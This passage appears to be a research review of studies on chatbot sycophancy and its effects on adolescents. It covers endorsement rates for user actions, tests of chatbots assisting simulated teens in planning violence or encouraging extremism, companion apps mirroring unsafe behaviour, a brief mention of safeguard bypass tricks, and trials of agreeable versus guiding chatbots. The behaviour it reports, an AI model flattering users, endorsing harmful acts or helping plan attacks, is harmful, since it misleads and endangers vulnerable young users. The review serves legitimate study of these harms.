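Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025. Four were proprietary (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7). Anyone can download the other seven (three versions of Meta's Llama, two models from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5). The GPT-4o version was from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

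The researchers used three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a professional columnist or a highly rated Reddit comment. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, limited to posts where its members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements that mention a potentially harmful action, such as lying to an employer or forging a signature.

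On the advice requests, the models endorsed the user's action 87% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the human advisers. On the forum posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases, and the forum in none. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging in a tree because the park had no bins. A human replied that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". On the statements about harmful actions, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time on average, but there were no human answers for comparison.

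The article's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is best read as a gap of 49 percentage points, since the gaps were 48 points on the advice requests and 51 on the forum posts. On the advice requests, the models' rate of 87% was more than twice the human rate of 39%.

The forum result is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure is zero because the researchers picked posts where people had blamed the poster. The models had to give a verdict without explanation, and random verdicts would have cleared about half of the posters, so the 51% could come from poor judgement as easily as from favouring the user. A better test would also report how often the models blamed posters whom forum users had cleared. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the endorsement rate was 56%.

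### What the endorsement rate leaves out

For the advice requests and the harmful actions, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the replies into four groups: explicit endorsement, explicit non-endorsement, implicit endorsement and neutral. The endorsement rate uses only the explicit replies:

endorsement rate = explicit endorsements / (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)

The researchers had a good reason for this, because two people who checked a sample agreed on 84% of the replies when they only had to tell endorsement from non-endorsement, but on just 49% when they used all four groups. However, the rate leaves out 57 to 86% of each model's replies to the advice requests, and 64 to 92% of its replies about harmful actions.

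The table uses counts from the 2025 version to add those replies back into the results on harmful actions for seven of the models.

| Model | Explicitly endorsed | Explicitly did not endorse | Implicit or neutral | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4% | 3% | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8% | 19% | 73% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9% | 27% | 64% | 25% |
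| GPT-4o | 15% | 7% | 78% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 7% | 76% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 12% | 70% | 59% |

GPT-5 has more than twice the endorsement rate of Gemini 1.5 Flash, even though it explicitly endorsed harmful actions about half as often. Its rate is high because it hardly ever objected. No model explicitly endorsed more than 18% of the harmful actions, so the 47% average doesn't mean that chatbots praise nearly half of them.

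Replies the rate leaves out may still do harm. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If a boy mentions that he plans to forge his father's signature and the chatbot helps him word the letter, he may reasonably conclude that the forgery isn't serious.

When giving ordinary advice, the human advisers explicitly declined to endorse the user's action in 19% of their answers, while the models did so in 2 to 7%. The models varied much more in how often they endorsed an action, from 11 to 40%, and two of the smaller ones did so about as often as the humans, at 12%. The models therefore differed from people more consistently in how rarely they objected than in how often they endorsed. This is relevant to the boy who starts telling a chatbot his shoplifting stories, because the danger was that he would escape the objections he hears from other people. But strangers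 on Reddit and newspaper columnists are probably blunter than a teenager's friends, so the gap between a chatbot and a friend may be smaller.

All 11 models explicitly endorsed a smaller share of harmful actions than of actions in ordinary advice requests, whereas deviancy training requires approval that favours rule-breaking. The size of the gap varied between models. GPT-5 endorsed 4% of the harmful actions and 39% of those in ordinary requests, while GPT-4o came much closer to endorsing both equally, at 15% and 19%.

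This comparison is rough. The advice requests came with their context, while the harmful actions were mostly single sentences taken from longer posts. Only 5% of those sentences were about illegal acts and 1% about cheating at school. The largest category, at 18%, was harm to relationships. Some of the actions were only arguably harmful. For example, one writer planned to make someone wait for a video call without explaining why. Gemini called this passive-aggressive, while GPT-5 treated it as a reasonable boundary and suggested how to word it. A sensible friend might have said either. The test also didn't measure how amused or interested the replies sounded.

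### Violent and extremist talk

Tests using accounts that posed as teenagers have produced more alarming results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the accounts appeared to belong to 13-year-old boys and that the testers used 18 scenarios about planning violent attacks. Gizmodo reports that they ran each combination twice, which gave 720 replies.

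Eight of the ten chatbots gave a supposed attacker detailed help more than half the time, according to Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026). Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time. Claude and Snapchat's My AI mostly refused. Claude also discouraged the supposed attacker in 76% of its replies, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

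These rates mainly measure how often chatbots supplied information, which is different from approving. Newser notes that chatbots often combined the language of crisis support with specific help. Such a reply could endanger other people without rewarding the boy's interest in violence the way a friend's laughter would. Character.AI is a closer match to deviancy training, because it encouraged violence unprompted in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. If each chatbot gave an equal share of the 720 replies, it did so in seven of 72, or about one in ten. DeepSeek's cheerful sign-off to one supposed attacker also comes close, because it added warmth to the information.

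The scenarios also differ from what the boy with the energy drink would type. He wants a reaction to something he has already done, not help with anything, and a chatbot that refuses every request for dangerous information could still call his story hilarious. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, makes this distinction in Elevate, its test of 11 chatbots. Its adviser Mackenzie Rice tells Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that some scenarios are requests for information, while in others the user expresses a grievance and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it.

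Dukić and colleagues at ISD tested approval more directly. Two analysts each held conversations of up to ten turns with ten chatbots, about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. In some, the analyst played someone curious or aggrieved who held no extremist views. In others, the analyst played someone who already held extremist beliefs or wanted to act on them. Neither analyst posed as a teenager. The chatbots were ChatGPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Meta AI, Character.ai, Replika, Nomi and Arya, which belongs to Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use. The analysts coded all 1,800 replies.

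Arya actively encouraged the user's views in 76% of its replies, often adding extremist ideas the user had not mentioned. Of the chatbots in these tests, it comes closest to a friend who responds to every story with a more extreme one. But a teenager would have to seek Arya out, so its users may already hold fairly extreme views.

The nine mainstream chatbots behaved very differently. They challenged the user in 55% of replies, accepted the user's claims without criticism in 20%, and encouraged them in fewer than 2%. Uncritical acceptance was most common, at 25%, when the user was curious or aggrieved. It fell to 14% with a convinced user and rose to 20% with one who wanted to act. The 25% figure is probably the most relevant to teenagers, because a boy trying out an ugly idea for the first time will usually sound curious, and an objection may do the most good at that point.

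The chatbots also differed a great deal in how often they accepted the user's claims uncritically. Nomi did so in 49% of its replies, Replika in 42.5%, Gemini in 24%, Character.ai in 21% and Meta AI in 19%. The rates for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok ranged from 3 to 7%. The three companions, Nomi, Replika and Character.ai, also gave 33 of the 54 mainstream replies that the analysts rated as high risk.

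Part of this gap may come from the personalities the researchers gave the companions, which were "judgement-free", edgy and loyal, among other traits. The general assistants had no such instructions, so the test can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of the personality. The difference may not matter much for a teenager, because companion apps let users choose a personality.

Dukić and colleagues also recorded whether each reply validated the user's feelings, separately from whether it accepted the user's claims. Their results suggest that a chatbot can acknowledge a user's anger without agreeing about who is to blame. ChatGPT validated feelings in 43% of its replies, one of the highest rates in the test, but it rarely accepted extremist claims and never encouraged them. Across all the chatbots, replies that offered counterarguments validated feelings more often (39%) than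 replies that accepted the user's claims (26%).

The chatbots' responses became somewhat riskier as conversations went on. On a scale from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), the average score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's score started at 1.4 and rose by 1.5 points, and it sometimes adopted views that it had rejected at the start. ChatGPT's score rose by 0.3 and Claude's did not rise. These increases could mean that chatbots gradually adopt the user's framing, but some of the increase may come from better-aimed prompts, because the researchers had asked the analysts to press harder wherever they noticed a weakness.

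Dukić and colleagues also found that 39% of uncritical replies were followed by another, which they take as a sign that conversations settle into a pattern. Most of that 39% could reflect differences between products, since a chatbot that often accepts users' claims will often do so twice in a row. If each chatbot had kept to its own average rate regardless of its previous reply, the figure would still have been about 32%. The remaining seven points are better evidence that one uncritical reply makes another more likely, though the analysts' choice of prompts could also have contributed to them.

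### Distress and dwelling

Most tests with distressed users cover emergencies. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* describes an earlier CCDH test in which ChatGPT returned harmful content for more than half of 1,200 prompts, on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* covered a newer CCDH test with simulated children, in which 41% of replies were harmful. Simple tricks to bypass the safeguards raised this to 82%. ChatGPT also wrote a farewell letter for a simulated 13-year-old and, in almost every case, did not send parents the alerts OpenAI had promised.

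The fall from over half to 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT became safer, because the two tests may have used different prompts and standards. Both tests are evidence of serious failures with teenagers in danger. They have little bearing on the girl who retells her quarrel for the fifth time, since she isn't in danger and a chatbot could keep her talking all evening without giving a reply that CCDH would count as harmful.

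Common Sense Media tested something closer to her case when it assessed ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, says that testers posed as teenagers, some of them in crisis. The chatbot had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots often use to prolong a conversation, but it still used other language that invited the teenager to stay. Common Sense Media called these cues "pervasive even in crisis situations". OpenAI replied that the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work.

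A chatbot's invitation to keep talking resembles one component of co-rumination, but whether it harms a teenager depends on what follows. A girl in crisis might be better off talking until she has agreed to ring her sister than closing the app to be alone. Counting invitations to continue can't distinguish that conversation from one that keeps going over the same problem.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, studied longer exchanges with Replika. They had a language model play nine people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or an "incel" identity (men who resent women for rejecting them). A clinical psychologist reviewed the character descriptions. The characters did not represent teenagers in particular. Each simulated user exchanged 40 introductory messages with Replika, then went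 through a series of difficult situations, each lasting up to 15 turns. This produced 1,674 pairs of messages.

Juneja and Lomidze classed 15.2% of Replika's replies as harmful, mostly because Replika mirrored or normalized something unsafe. The rate reached 56.2% when the users with post-traumatic stress talked about using drugs or alcohol, and 31.2% when the incel users talked about violence. These two rates are imprecise because each situation had so few turns, but they suggest that Replika was least likely to object in the situations where it most needed to. Replika was also playing the user's boyfriend or girlfriend, a role that may discourage criticism.

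The findings on tone are more relevant to dwelling on problems. A program that labels emotions in text classed 39.8% of Replika's replies as curious and 20.7% as caring, while disapproval was nearly absent. Juneja and Lomidze think the curiosity draws users into saying more and keeps them engaged. Similarly, the companions Dukić and colleagues tested wrote short replies that often ended with a question. The anxious characters' situations included seeking reassurance and imagining disasters, so some of these exchanges must have looked a lot like co-rumination.

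But a label for curiosity would cover both a question that sends the girl back to the quarrel, such as "What exactly did she write?", and one that might help her leave it behind, such as "What would you like to happen on Saturday?" The rates for harmful replies, missed crises and invitations to stay also don't show how often a chatbot goes back over a problem the user has already described or moves on to a plan. The evidence that chatbots encourage dwelling is therefore indirect, although it is enough to make the idea plausible.

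Results like these also go out of date quickly, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share of harmful actions that OpenAI's model explicitly endorsed fell from 15% to 4%, but the share it explicitly declined to endorse also fell, from 7% to 3%. The two reports from autumn 2026 are both about ChatGPT and concentrate on teenagers in distress, so they provide little evidence of how the latest models would respond to a boy boasting about a stolen can.

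## What do experiments show about people whom a chatbot validates?

Adults whose chatbot takes their side in a quarrel end up more certain that they were right, and less willing to make amends, than adults whose chatbot criticises them. Over several weeks, an agreeable chatbot seems to have little effect on mood, but people become slightly more eager to bring it their problems and slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Chatbots that guide people through a problem have reduced distress in many trials. Almost all of this evidence comes from adults. In the most relevant experiment with young adolescents, participants read a chatbot's conversations instead of having their own.

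### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues counted how often chatbots side with users and ran three experiments on how this affects people. They preregistered all three, recording their plans before collecting data so that they could not pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. The 2,405 participants lived in the United States and were 38 years old on average.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In each conflict, forum members had blamed the person who described it, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Each participant read a randomly assigned reply that either endorsed what they had supposedly done or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They also rated how far they thought they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, try to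 improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some had a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the rest had one that disapproved. The table shows the difference between the agreement and disapproval conditions in each experiment, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

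| Experiment | What else varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict (804 people) | Warm or machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict (801 people) | Whether a person or an AI had supposedly replied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels. In the live chat, average willingness to make amends was about 4.4 with the agreeable chatbot and 4.9 with the disapproving one, so even people whose chatbot had taken their side leaned towards making amends. People know far more about a quarrel they have lived through than one they have just read about, and probably have firmer views on it. It is also harder to say that the agreeable chatbot misled anyone in the live chat, because nobody outside these quarrels had judged them,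 and some participants who became surer that they were right may have been right.

The participants' letters to the other person come closest to a measure of conduct. In them, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the chatbot disapproved, compared with 50% after it agreed. The gap is large, but writing an apology in an experiment is much easier than making one in real life. Cheng and colleagues also found that agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may help to explain the effect, because the girl has less reason to wonder what the classmate might have been thinking if the chatbot never mentions it.

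People trusted the agreeable chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as objective, fair or honest. A girl who mistakes its agreement for an impartial opinion has good reason to consult it again after her next quarrel. But each participant had only one session, so the experiments can't show whether people would go back or what would happen if they did.

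### Tone and labels

The chatbot's friendliness did not explain these results. In the experiment that varied tone, warmth made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not alter the effect of agreement. Making chatbots blunter would therefore probably not help if they still agreed with users. A chatbot should also be able to disagree kindly, for example by sympathising with the girl's hurt while questioning her plan to get the classmate dropped from Saturday's party.

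Knowing that a reply came from a program did not protect people either. In the experiment that varied the label, a program generated every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. These participants trusted the source more and rated the replies more highly, but agreement shifted participants' judgement by a similar amount under either label. A notice saying "this is an AI" therefore seems a weak defence against flattery, though it may be useful for other reasons.

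This result also bears on whether a teenager would care about a chatbot's approval. In Cohen and Prinstein's chat room, influence depended on how popular the supposed sender was. The supposed person in Cheng and colleagues' experiment was a stranger to the participant, so a chatbot may be about as influential as an anonymous adviser and still much less influential than a popular friend. Participants who thought their adviser was objective were more affected by its agreement. A teenager who treats a chatbot as a neutral authority might also be more affected, though the researchers only measured this belief and did not manipulate it.

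### Agreement, or the lack of an objection?

These results are hard to interpret because the agreeing chatbot was compared with a disapproving one. Agreement may have made people more stubborn, or it may have had no effect while disapproval changed people's minds. Either could produce the same gap between the groups. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group to separate these explanations, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval.

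*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Cheng co-wrote, also tests a neutral chatbot. This chatbot presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a second pass by the model removed any validating language. In one experiment with 1,099 participants, people who used the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. In a separate three-week trial, people with the agreeable chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one.

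These results concern blame and certainty, not willingness to apologise, so they don't overturn the earlier ones. But they do suggest that much of the gap came from objections changing people's minds. If so, a chatbot that calmly lists what the classmate might have meant could leave the girl about as convinced as one that takes her side, because neither raises the objection that a sensible sister might have made.

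In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but questions their methods. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's objection that comparing chatbots with highly rated online comments and expert answers may not capture real social interactions, in which people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

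Cheng and colleagues reply in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison group depends on the role a chatbot plays. They compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often see chatbots as neutral outsiders, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They leave open whether close friends would agree more or less than chatbots do.

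Meng's objection applies mainly to the counts of how often chatbots and people agree. It does not affect the randomized comparisons, because every participant got a reply from a program. The objection does matter for the girl, whose best friend may already be firmly on her side. The experiment on tone eases Meng's worry about empathy, since warmth and agreement could be separated.

### What young adolescents prefer

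In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed two short conversations to 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5. In each, a pupil complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The "relational" chatbot talks like a friend, says it cares and promises to always be there. The "transparent" chatbot is polite and supportive but points out that AI has no feelings, and mentions what many students experience.

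Among the 253 adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Another 27 adolescents, nearly one in ten of the full sample, did not want to talk to either. Parents, who were choosing for their child, were more cautious. Of those with a view, 53% chose the relational chatbot and 29% the transparent one.

The adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like, likeable and trustworthy, but not significantly more helpful. The largest difference was in emotional closeness (3.6 out of 5 versus 2.8). Girls co-ruminate more than boys, but boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did on every measure, which is a reason not to assume that friendly chatbots appeal mainly to girls.

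Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style may appeal especially to vulnerable adolescents. Those who preferred it had worse family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. Their depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. But on the anxiety scale, where the norm is 50, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot were about average at 51, while the 35 or so who preferred the transparent one were unusually low at 45. The family relationship scores, 47 for the relational group and 52 for the transparent group, fit the researchers' conclusion better.

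We can learn little about validation itself from this experiment, because both chatbots treated the pupil's feelings as understandable and encouraged the pupil to speak to the group. Both conversations ended with a plan to do so the next day, which makes them quite unlike co-rumination. The researchers meant the chatbots to differ only in style, but the transparent one also suggested that the group may have overlooked the ideas unintentionally. Some adolescents may have preferred the other chatbot because it seemed more firmly on the pupil's side. They were reading about somebody else's problem, so their choices can't show how long they would have talked to either chatbot, or how they would have felt afterwards.

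Adults showed a similar preference in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, in which 500 participants tried agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. Of these participants, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one. They were more likely than those who preferred another chatbot to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

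### Weeks of conversation

Talking to a chatbot often improves a person's mood briefly. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people were happier after five-minute conversations with a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially when the topic was very negative. The review *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment in which venting to a chatbot reduced young adults' negative feelings more than the alternative did, at least when they were fairly agitated. These results are evidence against the idea that discussing a problem with a chatbot immediately makes people feel worse, but neither experiment had people return to one problem repeatedly, as friends do when they co-ruminate.

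Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial is the most relevant of the longer trials because it directly varied how agreeable the chatbot was. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations on topics the researchers had chosen because agreement might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or thinking of ending a friendship.

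The agreeable chatbot did not raise or lower people's mood more than the neutral or challenging one did. It did not make its users less humble about their opinions than the neutral one did, and they spent as much time with other people. However, they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 5.7 in the neutral group. Their preference for asking friends and family for advice over asking the chatbot was also weaker, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating.

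Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because the chatbot came close to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. Their statistics are consistent with this, but they could not randomly assign people to feel understood. In a related experiment with 592 adults, those who had a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot expected that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

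For co-rumination, that last finding could be good or bad. A girl who feels she has said enough may spare her friend another account of a quarrel, and may stop thinking about it. But she also loses the chance that someone will disagree with her. The experiment measured what people expected of their next conversation, so it doesn't show whether they would have dropped the subject or taken it back to the chatbot.

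Other trials have varied how personal or friendly the conversations are. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to type or use one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

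People who discussed personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (a coefficient of 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4), but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. This is weak evidence about dwelling on problems, because a typical personal topic was what the user felt most grateful for. Across the whole trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell a little. The trial had no group that did not use a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause of these declines.

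The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers did not randomize how long people used it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could still have caused both the loneliness and the extra use.

A chatbot may also become harder to give up as it becomes less enjoyable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal workings to produce five versions, from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points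 more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The friendlier versions also left people sadder, by an average of 6 points, when conversations ended.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics. Those who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. This resembles the co-rumination loop, which can also continue without relief. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The trial also tested friendliness, which is different from agreement. A warm tone had no effect on people's judgement in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but a combination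 of friendly behaviours affected people's attachment in this trial. Friendliness and agreement might therefore need different safeguards.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot's memory strengthens these effects. For five consecutive days, 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot. It used summaries of earlier conversations for some people, questionnaire answers for others, and no personal information for the rest. People's views of the chatbot, including how close they felt to it, changed over the five days, mostly because they kept using it rather than because it had information about them.

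The researchers' pilot, with 119 people, may be more revealing. They noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, as a co-ruminating friend might. They then changed its instructions in every group to prevent this. That was responsible, but it means the trial can't show how escalation affects people. Their experience also suggests that developers can find and reduce the behaviour when they look for it.

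Experiments comparing companion chatbots with other activities show little sign that the chatbots help or harm people much over a few weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with Replika or played word games every day for 21 days. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the two groups, 183 participants in all, showed no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

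UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with participants closer to adolescence, 296 students in their first term of university. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. This supports the worry that chatbots displace human contact, but the students texted a stranger in the same situation, whereas co-rumination involves a friend who wants to hear about a quarrel again.

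These trials mostly measured loneliness, attachment and attitudes, and rumination was not among their main outcomes. They also lasted only weeks, so they could have missed a harm as slow and modest as the one in the peer studies.

### Chatbots built to guide

Most of the evidence of benefit comes from therapeutic chatbots. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 randomized trials with 29,637 participants and pooled 26 of the trials. Compared with control groups, chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations, depressive symptoms by 0.43, and anxiety by 0.37. These effects are useful, given that chatbots are inexpensive and available at any hour.

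The review covered people aged roughly 15 to 39, so it provides little evidence about younger teenagers. It included only chatbots designed to relieve distress or promote healthy behaviour. Results were most consistent for systems that choose from prepared replies, and promising but inconclusive for systems that generate their own, as ChatGPT does. The benefit for anxiety is also in doubt. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled a narrower set of trials and found a similar effect on depression (0.40) but almost none on anxiety (0.03, from eight trials).

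Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI help you get over your breakup?*, tested *overit*, a chatbot designed to avoid simply validating users. In a single conversation of about 20 minutes, it asks what happened and looks for a belief that keeps the person unhappy, such as the idea that a breakup proves they will never recover. It then examines the evidence for that belief, suggests other interpretations and ends the conversation. The designers thought that a model told both to validate and to challenge would tend to slip back into validating, so they gave it instructions for one stage at a time and had a second run of the model check whether it had really challenged the belief.

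A trial randomly assigned 254 British and American adults who had been through a breakup to use the chatbot *overit* or only to complete surveys. After a week, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among those who used *overit* and by 3.7 among those who only completed surveys, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, the difference had shrunk to 0.26, mainly because the survey-only group had kept recovering. *Overit* may simply have helped people get over the breakup sooner, which would still be worthwhile.

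The trial has weaknesses. A third of the participants did not complete the one-week survey. Those who used *overit* saw their own distress scores, which may have affected their later answers. The breakups had happened nearly 18 months earlier on average, so the trial provides little evidence about recent ones. Users generally rated *overit* as empathetic and trustworthy, although some found its directness uncomfortable. At least for adults, then, a chatbot can question someone's beliefs about a painful event without seeming cold.

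Only one of these studies made rumination a main outcome, and it is much smaller. In *Large Language Model–Based Intervention for Emotion Regulation and Rumination Among University Students*, Fakouri, Khodabakhshi-Koolaee and colleagues (2026) gave 15 students eight structured sessions with ChatGPT and compared them with 15 who received nothing. On a scale from 22 to 88, the ChatGPT group's average rumination score fell from 51 to 36, and the improvement lasted three months.

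That is a very large change, and there are good reasons to be careful with it. The students had volunteered and probably liked the idea of AI help, while the others got no attention at all. The article describes the allocation as quasi-randomized in one place and random in another, and the analysis uses a total score that combines brooding with reflection. But the study is useful because it used ordinary ChatGPT, and the guidance came from prompts the researchers supplied. In these prompts, students asked, for example, whether a recurring thought was rational, or what to do when they caught themselves repeating it. A girl who asks ChatGPT what "whatever" meant gives it a very different task.

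Comparing these results with the experiments on agreement doesn't show that guidance helps while validation harms. Researchers mostly compared the guiding chatbots with no help or with ordinary information, and the agreeable ones with other chatbots. Guiding chatbots also differ from agreeable ones in many ways, since they may teach exercises, set a goal and end the session. *Overit*'s users might have improved just as much by telling a sympathetic listener about the breakup. The trials of guiding chatbots do show that talking to a chatbot about distress need not make people worse, and can help when the chatbot guides the conversation.

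Researchers need to compare guiding and validating chatbots directly to find out whether the guidance matters. Menzel and colleagues propose testing *overit* against a chatbot that offers support without challenging beliefs. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot of this kind with 185 adults, who got a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or only questionnaires. But with about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and two decent chatbots may well differ by less.

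Trials with teenagers may be harder to complete. In *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth*, Fujita, Yano and colleagues (2025) report that a randomized trial in Japan was terminated. The trial was meant to test a chatbot with young people waiting for psychiatric care.

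## Do teenagers who confide in chatbots fare worse?

Teenagers who turn to chatbots when they are upset are more likely than others to be depressed, anxious or lonely. In the largest survey, they were about twice as likely to have emotional problems. Much of that gap probably exists because unhappy teenagers look for someone or something to talk to. The few studies that followed people over time found only weak and inconsistent signs that chatbots made them unhappier, and none recorded how the chatbots replied.

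### How many teenagers do this?

Estimates of how many teenagers confide in chatbots range from under 3% to nearly 60%. The lowest is from *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), in which 2.7% of 24,132 pupils in English secondary schools and colleges had used AI for mental health support in the past year. The figure was 25% in *AI and Teenagers*, a survey of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity concerned with youth violence. It also covered the past year.

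Age explains little of this difference. More than half of the pupils in the lower estimate were in the school years for ages 11 to 14, but even if none of these younger pupils had used AI in this way, the figure for the older pupils would be only about 6%. The framing of the question probably matters more. The pupils saw AI in a list of places to get mental health support, alongside websites and specialist services, whereas many other surveys ask people what they use AI for. Okechukwu and colleagues think their approach may have made the estimate conservative. A girl who asks ChatGPT what a classmate meant by "whatever" might not think of that as mental health support. The sample was also unusual, since most of the schools were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool and a quarter of the participants never reached the question.

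Estimates of how many teenagers confide in chatbots can vary greatly with the wording of the question, even within one group of pupils. Myers, Kouros and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents’ Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support*, surveyed 2,458 American pupils aged 11 to 18 in late 2025. About half had used chatbots for "socioemotional support", 21% had shared mental health concerns with one, and 13% had used one to improve their mental health.

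The RAND figure of 19.2% for Americans aged 12 to 21 falls between these extremes. It comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) and counts anyone who said they had sought a chatbot's advice even once when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Use was most common at ages 18 to 21 (24.1%). Without that group, the figure is about 16% for ages 12 to 17.

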